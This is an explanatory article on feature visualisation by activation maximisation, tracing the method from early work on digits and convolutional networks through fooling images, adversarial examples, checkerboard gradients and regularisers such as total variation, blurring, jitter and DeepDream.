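# Feature visualisation by activation maximisation, from convolutional networks to vision transformers

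## How an image is computed that excites a chosen neuron

Activation maximisation is a method for studying a trained neural network. It computes an input, usually an image, that makes a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. The method keeps the network fixed and changes the image a little at a time until the response is high. Researchers then examine the image for clues to what that part of the network detects, which might be stripes, fur or a whole ladybird. Making such images is more broadly called feature visualisation, and activation maximisation is the main way of doing it.

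In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly at edges of a certain orientation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune begin their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), with that experiment and treat activation maximisation as the same search for a cell's preferred stimulus. An artificial neuron is much easier to study than a cat's, because the researcher knows every connection and can calculate how a small change to any pixel would change the response. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues built the method on that calculation and named it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009).

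### Layers, neurons and channels

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A series of layers then transforms it. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, usually adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training finds good values for the weights and biases.

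Researchers developed the method mostly on convolutional networks. In a convolutional layer, the weights are grouped into small blocks called filters. Erdem's lecture slides, *Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the example of a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels and a filter of 5 × 5 × 3 weights. The filter multiplies each of the 75 numbers in one patch of the image by the matching weight and sums the results, then slides to the next position and repeats. Without padding at the borders, the filter fits in 28 × 28 positions, so it produces 784 outputs from the same 75 weights. The output at one position is a neuron, and all 784 together are a channel. A layer has many filters and therefore many channels, and the next layer's filters slide over the whole stack of channels.

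A neuron in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the image, its receptive field, and the patch grows with depth. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the patch's size by working backwards from the neuron. A stretch r positions wide in one layer depends on s·r + (k − s) positions in the layer below, where k is the filter's width and s is its stride, the distance it moves at each step. For two layers of 3 × 3 filters with stride 1, the width grows from 1 to 3 to 5, so the neuron depends on a 5 × 5 patch. With stride 2 in the lower layer, the patch would be 7 × 7. Pixels outside the receptive field have no effect on the neuron, so an image computed for a single neuron can form a pattern only inside that patch.

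The last layers of a classifier are usually fully connected, so every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) studied a network with five convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others, followed by fully connected layers that ended in 1,000 outputs. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and each output was the score for one ImageNet class. The softmax function converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one.

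### Following the gradient back to the pixels

Activation maximisation and training both rely on backpropagation. This method applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output backwards, to compute the derivative of a chosen quantity with respect to every value used to calculate it. In training, the quantity is the error on a labelled image, and the training program uses the derivatives with respect to the weights to adjust them, leaving the image unchanged. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains that activation maximisation instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image, with the response of one neuron replacing the training error.

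The derivative with respect to the image has one number per pixel and colour, which gives the rate at which the neuron's output would rise if the pixel's value in that colour rose. Erhan and colleagues write out the gradient for a neuron in the second layer of a network whose first layer uses the sigmoid, an S-shaped nonlinearity. The gradient is a weighted sum of the first layer's filters. The weight on each filter is the strength of its connection to the target neuron, multiplied by the slope of its sigmoid at the current image, so a first-layer neuron contributes almost nothing where its sigmoid is nearly flat. Simonyan and colleagues note that a ReLU passes the gradient back unchanged where its input was positive and blocks it everywhere else. With either nonlinearity, the gradient depends on the current image, so the program has to recalculate it after every change to the image.

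### The problem and the loop

Write x for the image and a(x) for the quantity to be raised, called the target. The general problem is

x* = argmax a(x) − λR(x)

where argmax means "the x that makes the following as large as possible". R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty on images that are unnatural in some respect, and the number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Simonyan and colleagues used the squared length of the image, the sum of the squares of all its pixel values. Erhan and colleagues had no penalty term and imposed a strict condition, that the image keep a fixed length.

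No formula gives the solution for a deep network. The function is not convex, which is to say that it may have many separate peaks, and the usual procedure climbs one of them:

1. Choose a starting image. Erhan and colleagues drew every pixel at random between 0 and 1. Simonyan and colleagues began from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result at the end.
2. Run the image forward through the network and read off the target.
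3. Run backpropagation from the target to the pixels to obtain the gradient of a(x), and subtract λ times the gradient of R(x).
4. Add a small multiple of the result to the image. That multiple is the step size.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds, or once the activation has passed a threshold or ceased to rise by much.

The number of rounds is modest. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), published in the online journal Distill, used 2,560 rounds with Adam, an update rule that adapts the step for each coordinate. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000 for all four networks it studied: three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The loop requires only that the architecture let a gradient reach the pixels.

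Several related techniques share parts of this method. Attribution maps, also called saliency maps, mark which pixels of a given image most affect the output. Simonyan and colleagues computed theirs with a single backward pass, without changing the image. Dataset examples are real images that strongly activate the target, found by searching a collection. Their drawback is that a picture of a dog with a tennis ball, for example, doesn't show which of the two mattered. Inversion searches for an image that reproduces the activations a given image produced in some layer, to find out what information the layer kept.

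### A neuron with two inputs

An example with a two-pixel image can be worked out by hand and shows most of what can go right and wrong. The neuron in this example computes ReLU(w·x) with weights w = (3, 4). Its output is three times the first pixel plus four times the second, or zero if that sum is negative.

The ascent starts at x = (1, 0), where the output is 3. The sum is positive, so the gradient equals the weights, (3, 4). A step of size 0.1 adds (0.3, 0.4) and gives x = (1.3, 0.4), with an output of 3.9 + 1.6 = 5.5. The next step gives (1.6, 0.8) and an output of 8. Each further step adds 2.5 to the output. After a hundred steps the input is (31, 40) and the output is 253. The problem as posed has no maximum, so more steps would keep raising the output, and in a picture the contrast would keep rising with it.

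If the input must have length 1, the output is greatest when the input points the same way as the weights, at (0.6, 0.8), where the output is 5. The loop approaches this input if it rescales to length 1 after every step. Erhan and colleagues did this with their images, but rescaled to the average length of the training examples. The first step, to (1.3, 0.4), becomes about (0.96, 0.29), with an output of 4.04, and later steps bring the output closer to 5. A penalty can lead to the same input. With R(x) equal to the squared length and λ = 2.5, the gradient to follow is (3, 4) − 5x, and the steps run from (1, 0) through (0.8, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.6) towards (0.6, 0.8), halving the remaining distance each time. A smaller λ would lead to a longer input in the same direction.

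Erhan and colleagues point out that for any neuron in the first layer, the resulting image is the neuron's own filter, scaled down, so one could display the weights instead. The method is more useful in higher layers, where no single set of weights describes what a neuron responds to.

Gradient ascent can also fail because of where it starts. At x = (−1, 0) the weighted sum is −3, so the ReLU's output and gradient are both zero, and the input never moves, whatever the step size. One remedy is to try a new random start. Another is to maximise the sum before the ReLU, which Erhan and colleagues define as the unit's activation. The gradient of this sum is (3, 4) everywhere, so two unconstrained steps of size 0.1 bring the input to (−0.4, 0.8), where the sum is 2 and the neuron is active.

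Limiting the input's length restricts how large it can be but does much less to determine what it looks like. Fleuret explains in *Optimizing inputs*, a lecture handout, that a classifier learns to tell classes apart, so an image that maximises its score "has no reason to be" realistic. Restricting pixels to legal values does not necessarily help either. Erhan and colleagues got worse pictures when they confined their images of digits to the range from 0 to 1. Most later work on the method has gone into finding a better R or another device with the same purpose.

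### What to maximise

Any quantity the network computes can be the target, provided its gradient with respect to the image can be computed. Olah and colleagues list the common choices, written here with n for the layer, (i, j) for a position in it, z for a channel and k for a class.

| Target | Quantity raised | What the image is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Output of channel z in layer n at position (i, j) | The pattern one filter responds to, at one place |
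| Channel | Sum of channel z over all positions | The same pattern, anywhere in the image |
| Whole layer | Sum of the squares of all outputs in layer n | Whatever already excites the layer, exaggerated |
| Logit | Score of class k before the softmax | Evidence for the class |
| Class probability | Output of the softmax for class k | Evidence for the class against all the others |

DeepDream, which produced Google's dream-like pictures of 2015, targeted a whole layer. Olah and colleagues targeted single channels for most of their own images. The neurons in a channel share their weights, so treating them together loses little and requires far fewer images. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* puts the number of neurons in a typical network in the millions. It gives a little over 5,000 channels for the convolutional layers of Inception V1, which Olah and colleagues studied under the name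 GoogLeNet, though that is still too many for most people to look carefully at an image of each.

The target can also be a weighted sum of several neurons, or the negative of one neuron's output, provided that one takes the value before the ReLU. Both are as easy to maximise as a single neuron. *Learned Features* reproduces two images for a unit of Inception V1, in which maximising the unit's output yields wheels and maximising its negative yields something that appears to have eyes.

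### Logits and probabilities

To find the image that best represents a class, most researchers maximise the class's logit rather than its probability. The softmax probability of class k is exp(aₖ) divided by the sum of exp(aⱼ) over all classes j, so it depends only on differences between logits. Suppose there are three classes, each with a logit of 2 and a probability of one third. Raising the chosen logit to 5 lifts its probability to 91 per cent, but so does leaving it at 2 and lowering the other two to −1. An image produced the second way might contain no more of the class than the starting image did.

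Simonyan and colleagues offered this explanation in 2013 for why maximising a class's probability gives poorer pictures. They also tried it, found the results "not visually prominent", and took that as confirmation. Olah and colleagues call it the standard explanation, and Zhu and Cangelosi repeated it in 2025.

Olah and colleagues suggest that the pictures may instead be poor because the softmax is hard to optimise through. The gradient formula set out by Nguyen and colleagues makes this plausible. The gradient of the chosen class's probability equals that probability multiplied by the difference between the gradient of the class's logit and the probability-weighted average gradient of all the logits. The other classes affect the gradient through that average. The multiplier causes a separate problem because it shrinks the gradient when the probability is low. In a network with 1,000 classes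 and a starting image that favours none of them, the multiplier is 0.001, so the first steps are a thousandth of the size they would be without it.

Maximising the logarithm of the probability can roughly separate the two explanations. The best image stays the same, because the logarithm rises whenever the probability does, but the multiplier disappears. If slow optimisation were the whole problem, this should fix it. Olah and colleagues report that an equivalent method did not seem better than using the raw probabilities. This result counts against slow optimisation, the alternative explanation they proposed, though they report it from experience and give no measurements. Nguyen and colleagues report that the logarithm works well, but their evidence comes from earlier work in which a second, generative network kept the images realistic. Olah and colleagues say that strong regularisation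 of that kind makes probabilities usable, so the two experiences may not conflict. The cause of the difference remains unsettled.

One drawback of maximising a logit is that nothing discourages the image from exciting other classes too. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the hartebeest, an African antelope. Maximising its logit is likely to produce an image that also strongly activates the output for the impala, and the impala's score may even end up higher. Such an image shows what the network associates with antelopes in general. The probability, or its logarithm, is in principle a better target for showing the features that set a hartebeest apart.

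## The first images, and why plain optimisation produces noise, 2009–2015

After Hubel and Wiesel's work on the cat, neuroscientists found cells that preferred stimuli much more specific than edges. Nguyen and colleagues mention in their survey cells that respond to faces, or even to one actress, Halle Berry. An experimenter can find such a preference only if the pictures shown to the cell include the right one. The idea of computing the picture instead is a little older than the name activation maximisation. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, a Stanford web page about a network from 2010, lists both a 2006 paper by Berkes and Wiskott and the 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues in its references.

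### Digits and small patches

Erhan and colleagues wanted to compare two kinds of deep network that learn without labelled data. In a deep belief net, each layer learns to model the statistics of the layer below, and the trained network can also run in reverse to generate examples. In a stacked denoising autoencoder, each layer learns to rebuild its input from a deliberately corrupted copy. The researchers trained both kinds on 2.5 million distorted versions of the 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, and on 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 × 12 pixels.

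They fixed the image's norm, imposed no other constraint, and ran the ascent from nine random starting images for each unit, keeping the result with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even in the third layer. This surprised them, because the response of a third-layer unit could have had many peaks. They wrote that either they had been lucky every time or the units' responses had a single main peak, at least on these data. They also fed every optimised pattern to the other units, and most patterns strongly activated only the unit they had been optimised for.

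For some third-layer units trained on digits, activation maximisation produced shapes resembling incomplete digits. On natural image patches, it produced gratings for the second layer of the deep belief net and corners for the higher layers of the autoencoder. The deep belief net's first-layer filters looked so unpromising that a researcher who saw only those might have dismissed the network, but the images for its second layer contained the oriented edges expected of a good model of natural images.

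Erhan and colleagues tried two other ways of depicting a unit. They held the unit on while the deep belief net generated examples, and they added up the filters of the layer below, weighted by their connections to the unit, as Lee and colleagues had done in 2008. The generated examples looked like whole digits, whereas activation maximisation gave parts of digits. Erhan and colleagues thought the parts might describe the unit more accurately, since all the other units also contribute to a generated digit. The weighted sums were less sharp and showed only some of what activation maximisation showed. The team compared the three methods by eye because it had no objective measure.

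When they enlarged the patches to 20 × 20 pixels, different starting points no longer led to the same image. They suspected that the method had worked so well because small patches and digits are simple, and doubted that a single image could describe a high-layer unit in a network trained on larger pictures. But they expected convolutional networks to help.

### Faces from unlabelled video

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, moved to images of 200 × 200 pixels. They trained an autoencoder with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. As in a convolutional network, each filter covered only a small region, but filters at different positions did not share weights. The training used no labels, not even for whether a frame contained a face.

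To find out whether any neuron had nevertheless become a face detector, the researchers ran 37,000 test images through the network, 13,026 of them faces, and looked for the neuron whose output best separated the two groups. The best one classified 81.7 per cent of the images correctly. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8 per cent, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74 per cent. When they retrained the network without the images in which a standard program had detected a face, the best neuron reached only 72.5 per cent.

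They then computed the neuron's preferred stimulus by maximising its output f(x) subject to ‖x‖ = 1, and the resulting image showed a face. Optimised images for two other neurons, picked in the same way, showed a cat's face and a human body. This was useful evidence because the optimisation did not use the test photographs. A neuron that told faces from other pictures by some accident of the test set, such as the background, would probably not have produced a face. The image is much weaker evidence of how selective the neuron was, and the neuron misclassified almost a fifth of the test images.

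### Classes in an ImageNet classifier

The training labels had fixed which output stood for which class, so Simonyan and colleagues did not have to search for the right neuron. They maximised the class's logit minus an L2 penalty, which grows with the image's squared length. They believed they were the first to apply the method to an ImageNet classifier, and they found the resulting images understandable. A single image typically combined several aspects of a class instead of showing one object.

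Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, reported that dog faces, fox ears and cup handles were recognisable in those images, sometimes repeated across the picture. Simonyan and colleagues had not reported how confidently their network classified the images, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with small changes, this time maximising the class's probability. They reached 99.99 per cent with images that were mostly unrecognisable. Regularisation made the images easier to recognise and slightly lowered the network's confidence. The recognisable parts of the early class images were therefore partly due to the regularisation penalty.

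### Adversarial images and fooling images

A related failure had already appeared in experiments that started from real photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network f give an image x a chosen wrong label. They minimised ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) being that label, with all pixels in their legal range. This is close to activation maximisation, except that it penalises the size of the change. They found such altered images, called adversarial examples, for every image they tried. AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches, though the alterations were too faint to see.

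Their experiments with MNIST show that the direction of the change matters much more than its size. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet left about half of them correctly classified.

Szegedy and colleagues also questioned whether single neurons were the right targets. They compared the real images that most strongly activated one unit with those that scored highest on a random weighted combination of all the units in its layer, which they called a random direction. The two sets seemed equally coherent to them, so they concluded that meaning lies in the layer's whole space of activations instead of in individual units. They compared the images by eye and did not test optimised ones. Olah and colleagues later reported in *Feature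 Visualization* that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

Nguyen and colleagues produced most of their images with an evolutionary algorithm, and had hoped that people would recognise them. Their program kept the best image so far for each class, altered a copy at random, and replaced the old image whenever the network gave the new one a higher probability. One version mutated each pixel separately, while the other mutated a small formula that computed colour from position, an approach that favours symmetry and repetition. They ran the program on AlexNet and on LeNet, a small digit classifier.

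| Network | How the program searched | The network's confidence in the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Evolution, separate pixels | Median 99.99% after 200 generations |
| LeNet | Evolution, formulas | Median 99.99% after 200 generations |
| AlexNet | Evolution, separate pixels | Median 21.59% after 20,000 generations; at least 99% for 45 of 1,000 classes |
| AlexNet | Evolution, formulas | Median 88.11% after 5,000 generations |
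| AlexNet | Gradient ascent | 99.99%, the level at which the ascent stopped |

The researchers called the unrecognisable results fooling images. Those evolved from separate pixels looked like television static. Those evolved from formulas were regular patterns, and a viewer who was told the class could often see a connection, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Some of these patterns contained many copies of one element. Deleting the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence a little, so the researchers suggested that such networks learn local details more than an object's overall structure. A fooling image can thus contain information about what a class score depends on while giving a very poor idea of the class.

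Some of the images also transferred between networks. With 1,000 possible labels, AlexNet gave 20.7 per cent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did. This would be very unlikely if every fooling image depended on a quirk of one network's weights.

Retraining made AlexNet harder to fool, but not LeNet. The researchers added a class for fooling images, retrained each network, and evolved new images against it. After 15 rounds, new images still reached 99.99 per cent confidence on LeNet. On AlexNet, a single round lowered the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. However, the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the fooling class, so it had partly learned to detect the formulas' style.

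### Far more images than photographs

There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 levels, a number with almost 1,900 digits. Nearly all of them look like static, and only a vanishingly small share show a numeral. A classifier has to give probabilities for any of these images, although it is trained only on images from the tiny share that resembles real data.

Nguyen and colleagues based their "leading hypothesis" on this imbalance. A classifier learns only where to put the boundaries between classes, so the region it assigns to a class may extend far beyond the training examples. An image deep inside that region can receive a high probability for that class without resembling any of them. A generative model also estimates how probable the image itself is, and a low estimate for static could in principle be used to discount the label. Nguyen and colleagues could not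 test this because generative models at the time did not work well on data as complex as ImageNet.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, supplied evidence for the first half of the hypothesis. They ran 10,000 images of random noise, with no optimisation, through a digit classifier. It gave 98.35 per cent of them a probability above one half for some digit, with an average confidence of 92.8 per cent on these mistakes. About two thirds of the noise values lay outside the legal range for a pixel, which made the test easier to fail. With CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they added one gradient step to the noise and obtained the class they wanted in 75.3 per cent of attempts on average. They argued that the elaborate patterns in the evolved images came from the search procedure, since plain noise could fool a network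 just as well.

The second half of the hypothesis, that a generative model would resist being fooled, has less support. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one classifier with generative training and found that it misclassified 97.5 per cent of adversarial digits. They concluded that being generative is not enough by itself, though another form of generative training might still help. Their test used altered digits, so it does not directly show how such a model would respond to static.

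### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the weakness as the combined effect of many small changes. If a unit computes w·x, and each of its n inputs changes by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every change raises the output. The total rise is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, so it grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

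Suppose an image has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and every weight has size 0.01. Changing each number by 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, raises the output by 5.9 if every change is in the direction that increases it. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the output would typically move by only 0.015. For a patch of 12 × 12 grey pixels, the size Erhan and colleagues used, the output could rise by at most about 0.006. Invisible changes can therefore raise the activation about a thousand times more in the larger image.

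The pattern that raises the output fastest does not have to resemble anything recognisable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a very simple classifier, a single weighted sum, to tell threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of images. The most damaging pattern of small changes had no visible connection with either digit, but adding it to the images at a strength of ε = 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate to 99 per cent.

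This arithmetic is exact for a weighted sum but a hypothesis for deep networks, based on the fact that ReLUs and similar functions behave linearly over wide ranges of input. Goodfellow and colleagues supported the hypothesis by moving an image steadily along one such direction. The logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This counted against Szegedy and colleagues' tentative suggestion that adversarial examples are extremely rare but scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the reals. Szegedy and colleagues had said they lacked a deep understanding of how often such examples occur. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity does not account for all the mistakes that different networks share.

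Activation maximisation repeats gradient steps hundreds or thousands of times, so a change that is invisible after one step can come to dominate the picture. In an example from the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, ascent from a random image towards AlexNet's "bell pepper" output produced fine-grained noise that the network classified as a bell pepper. Drawing a whole bell pepper would require coordinated changes across the image, and they point out that changing pixels separately does little to ensure this.

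### Checkerboards in the gradient

The arguments so far explain why meaningless images can score highly, but not why the noise is so fine (high-frequency), with values that alternate from one pixel to the next. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues trace an important part of this to the layers that shrink the image inside the network. These are convolutions with a stride above 1, and pooling layers, which replace each small block of values with a single number.

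*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A 2 × 2 filter with weights 1 and 1 in its top row and 1 and −1 in its bottom row moves over a 16 × 16 image with stride 2. The windows do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, and the gradient of the summed output with respect to that pixel equals that weight. The gradient is −1 at the lower right pixel of every 2 × 2 block and 1 at the other three, so the pattern repeats across the whole image. With stride 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights in turn, and its gradient would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

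Overlapping windows reduce the problem without removing it. A 3 × 3 filter with stride 2 reaches some pixels through four of its weights, some through two and some through only one. The windows of a 1 × 1 filter with stride 2, found in the widely used ResNet networks, don't overlap at all. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that such a filter skips three quarters of the pixels, which therefore receive no gradient. The paper reports that this adds noise to images reconstructed from a network's activations by gradient descent, a method closely related to activation maximisation. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) describes the general cause, which is that the backward pass through a strided convolution is a transposed convolution. The same operation leaves checkerboards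 in images when networks use it to enlarge them.

Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block, has a similar effect. The backward pass sends the whole gradient to the position that held the largest value, whereas average pooling would spread it evenly across the block. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the share of fine detail in the gradients of a ResNet and found that it jumped at each max-pooling layer. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly reduced it. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so much of the pattern comes from the architecture rather than training. They studied attribution maps and did not test optimised images. They also report consistent attribution results with a vision transformer.

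The grid stays in the same place, so each time the loop adds the gradient to the image, it favours largely the same pixels, and the pattern builds up into visible noise. This is one reason jitter, a small random shift of the image before each step, later proved so helpful.

Calculation and measurement have both firmly established that strides and pooling put high-frequency patterns into the gradient. It is less certain how much of the noise in the final images these patterns account for, and Olah and colleagues write that they "don't fully understand why these high frequency patterns form". Uneven gradients cannot be the whole cause of the method's failure, because evolution uses no gradient and still found static that LeNet classified as a digit with 99.99 per cent confidence. If a network's gradients were perfectly even, gradient ascent might reach such images less often, but the images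 would still exist.

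## The constraints that made the images legible, 2015–2017

A classifier can respond as strongly to static as to a photograph, so researchers who wanted legible images had to keep the search away from static. At first they used hand-made constraints, each aimed at a particular difference between the computed images and real ones. Extreme pixel values and fine noise were easier to correct than unnatural colours and repeated fragments of objects, because a simple formula can measure the first two.

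### Limits on brightness and on variation

*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) studied inversion, which reconstructs an image from the activations it produced. A classifier discards much of the low-level detail in a photograph, so they used two penalties to put plausible detail back.

One constraint was the α-norm, a penalty that raises the size of every pixel value to the power α and adds up the results. With α set to 6, doubling a pixel's value multiplies its penalty by 64, whereas the squared length that Simonyan and colleagues used would multiply it by 4. The α-norm therefore penalises extreme values heavily while barely affecting ordinary ones.

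The other was total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

R(x) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2)

Here i is the row, j is the column, and the sum runs over all pixels. The exponent β determines which kinds of change the term penalises most. For example, if brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row of pixels, then with β = 1 the penalty is 1 whether the rise is one sharp jump or ten steps of 0.1. A row that flips between 0 and 1 ten times has a penalty of 10, so this setting suppresses noise and preserves edges. With β = 2, the jump still has a penalty of 1 but the gradual slope has a penalty of only 0.1, so the optimisation tends to produce slopes rather than edges.

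With β set to 1, the total-variation penalty produced isolated bright or dark spikes. Mahendran and Vedaldi traced them to the layers that shrink the image by sampling it at certain positions. In two dimensions, the penalty for a sharp change depends on the length of its boundary, so it is small for a dot at each sampled position. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, applied the same penalties to activation maximisation. They kept β at 2 and added a strict upper limit on each pixel's intensity. The limit did not work well without the gradual penalty, because pixels tended to pile up at the maximum. Some kind of limit matters most in networks that lack normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range. In these networks, brightening the image raises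 the activation in proportion, as in the two-pixel example. They also scaled every term so that its typical value was about 1, which let them use nearly the same settings for very different networks.

### Decay, blurring and clipping

A penalty is not the only way to impose a constraint. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, took an ordinary gradient step and then passed the result through an operator r that made the image slightly more regular:

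x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

where η is the step size. This formulation is more general, since r can be an operation that does not correspond to the gradient of any penalty. They used four operators:

- Decay multiplies every pixel by 1 − θ, where θ is a small number. It restrains extreme values, and it weakens the rest of the picture at the same rate.
- Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. It suppresses fine noise, softens edges, and takes more computation than the others.
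- Clipping by size sets pixels with small values to zero.
- Clipping by contribution sets pixels to zero if they have little effect on the target.

Zero represented the average colour of the training images, because the researchers had subtracted that average from every input. Clipping therefore leaves a plain background where the picture is faint, and may remove faint but real context along with the noise.

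Applying a weak operator hundreds of times has a strong effect. In their earlier work on fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues blurred the image with a radius of 0.3 pixels after every step, while decaying it by 0.1 per cent and clipping the faintest fifth of its pixels. A hundred such blurs equal a single blur with a radius of 3 pixels. Yosinski and colleagues used this equivalence to save time by blurring only every few steps. Decay and blur also act at full strength however small the gradient step is, so a smaller step size makes the regularisation stronger relative to the gradient.

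The four operators worked better together than separately, and Yosinski and colleagues found good combinations by trying settings at random. The clearer images sometimes showed that a channel responded to more than its top training images suggested. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine training images with the highest activations all showed dogs' faces. When the researchers used a webcam, they saw the channel respond to flowers on a blanket too, and the optimised images partly reflected this.

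### Why smoothing also removes edges

Blurring and total variation penalties both suppress high frequencies. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, which is the number of cycles that fit across the picture. Noise that changes from one pixel to the next consists mostly of high-frequency waves, but sharp edges need them too. For example, a pattern of broad, equal black and white stripes is the sum of one wave that repeats as often as the stripes do and weaker waves at 3, 5, 7 and higher odd multiples of its frequency, with 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on of its strength. The weaker waves combine to sharpen each border, and without them black would fade gradually into white.

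A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel keeps about 93 per cent of a wave that repeats every 16 pixels, 29 per cent of one that repeats every 4 pixels, and about 1 per cent of one that alternates from pixel to pixel. The share depends only on the wavelength, so the blur weakens fine detail in the outline of a beak as much as it weakens static of the same wavelength.

*Feature Visualization* makes the same point by describing blurring as a penalty on the squared strength of each wave, weighted by frequency. It calls the bilateral filter, which Tyka tried in 2016, a slight improvement. This filter averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of a similar colour, so it mostly preserves strong edges.

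### DeepDream, jitter and enlargement

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog that June, presented the pictures that became known as DeepDream. Google released the code the following month, and people soon used it to transform their own photographs.

DeepDream can start from a photograph and exaggerate whatever a chosen layer already detects in it. It does this by maximising the sum of the squares of the layer's outputs. The gradient of a squared output a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so each neuron influences the picture in proportion to how active it is. If a cloud weakly activates a neuron that detects birds, the first step makes the cloud a little more like a bird. The neuron then responds more strongly and has more influence on the next step.

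The DeepDream team contributed two techniques to activation maximisation. The simpler was jitter, which randomly shifts the image before each step. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe it as changing the quantity being maximised from a(x) to E[a(shift(x, τ))], the average activation over random shifts τ. The program draws one new shift per step rather than computing this average, and the effects average out over many steps.

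Random shifts remove the checkerboard pattern from the average gradient in the earlier example. Without shifts, the pixel at one fixed position in every 2 × 2 block always had a gradient of −1 and the other three had 1. Random shifts line up each pixel with each of the filter's four weights equally often, so every pixel has the same average gradient, (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter made the structures larger and crisper in an image for AlexNet's "tree frog" output. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, saw no such benefit when they added jitter to total variation. Their total variation was stronger in one respect, since it ran 100 rounds of smoothing after every gradient step and kept edges sharp. They found jitter useful with Gaussian blur if the blur weakened during optimisation. Both teams judged the images by eye,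 so the disagreement may only mean that jitter matters less when another method has already removed the noise. Nguyen and colleagues also report that jitter did not fix unnatural colours or repeated fragments.

The team also optimised images at several sizes. The program optimises a small image, enlarges it and optimises it again. A neuron's receptive field has a fixed width in pixels, so it covers a larger share of a small image. Patterns formed at that stage become broad shapes when the image is enlarged. Later rounds fill in detail and can also start new, smaller copies of the same pattern.

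Nguyen and colleagues explain the repetition by noting that one gradient step on a picture of an ostrich can both strengthen the ostrich already there and begin drawing another head elsewhere, since both changes raise the activation. To favour a single object, they combined enlargement with restricted jitter in a five-phase schedule called centre-biased regularisation. Heavy smoothing in the first phase produced one blurred object. Over the first three phases, of 150 rounds each, they reduced the smoothing and the step size while enlarging the image from 227 to 272 and then 327 pixels across. The network received only windows from near the middle. A short fourth phase sharpened the central area, and a still shorter fifth evened out the sharpness by allowing windows from anywhere.

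The resulting images had far fewer duplicate objects, though some still contained more than one. The method is based on the assumption that objects sit in the middle of the frame, as they do in most ImageNet photographs, so a centred object in the result isn't evidence that the network has learned to respond to centred objects.

### Smoothing the gradient instead of the image

Øygard in 2015 and Mordvintsev in 2016 altered the gradient before adding it to the image, rather than altering the image directly. Øygard blurred the gradient, while Mordvintsev split it into frequency bands, from coarse to fine, and rescaled them so that none dominated.

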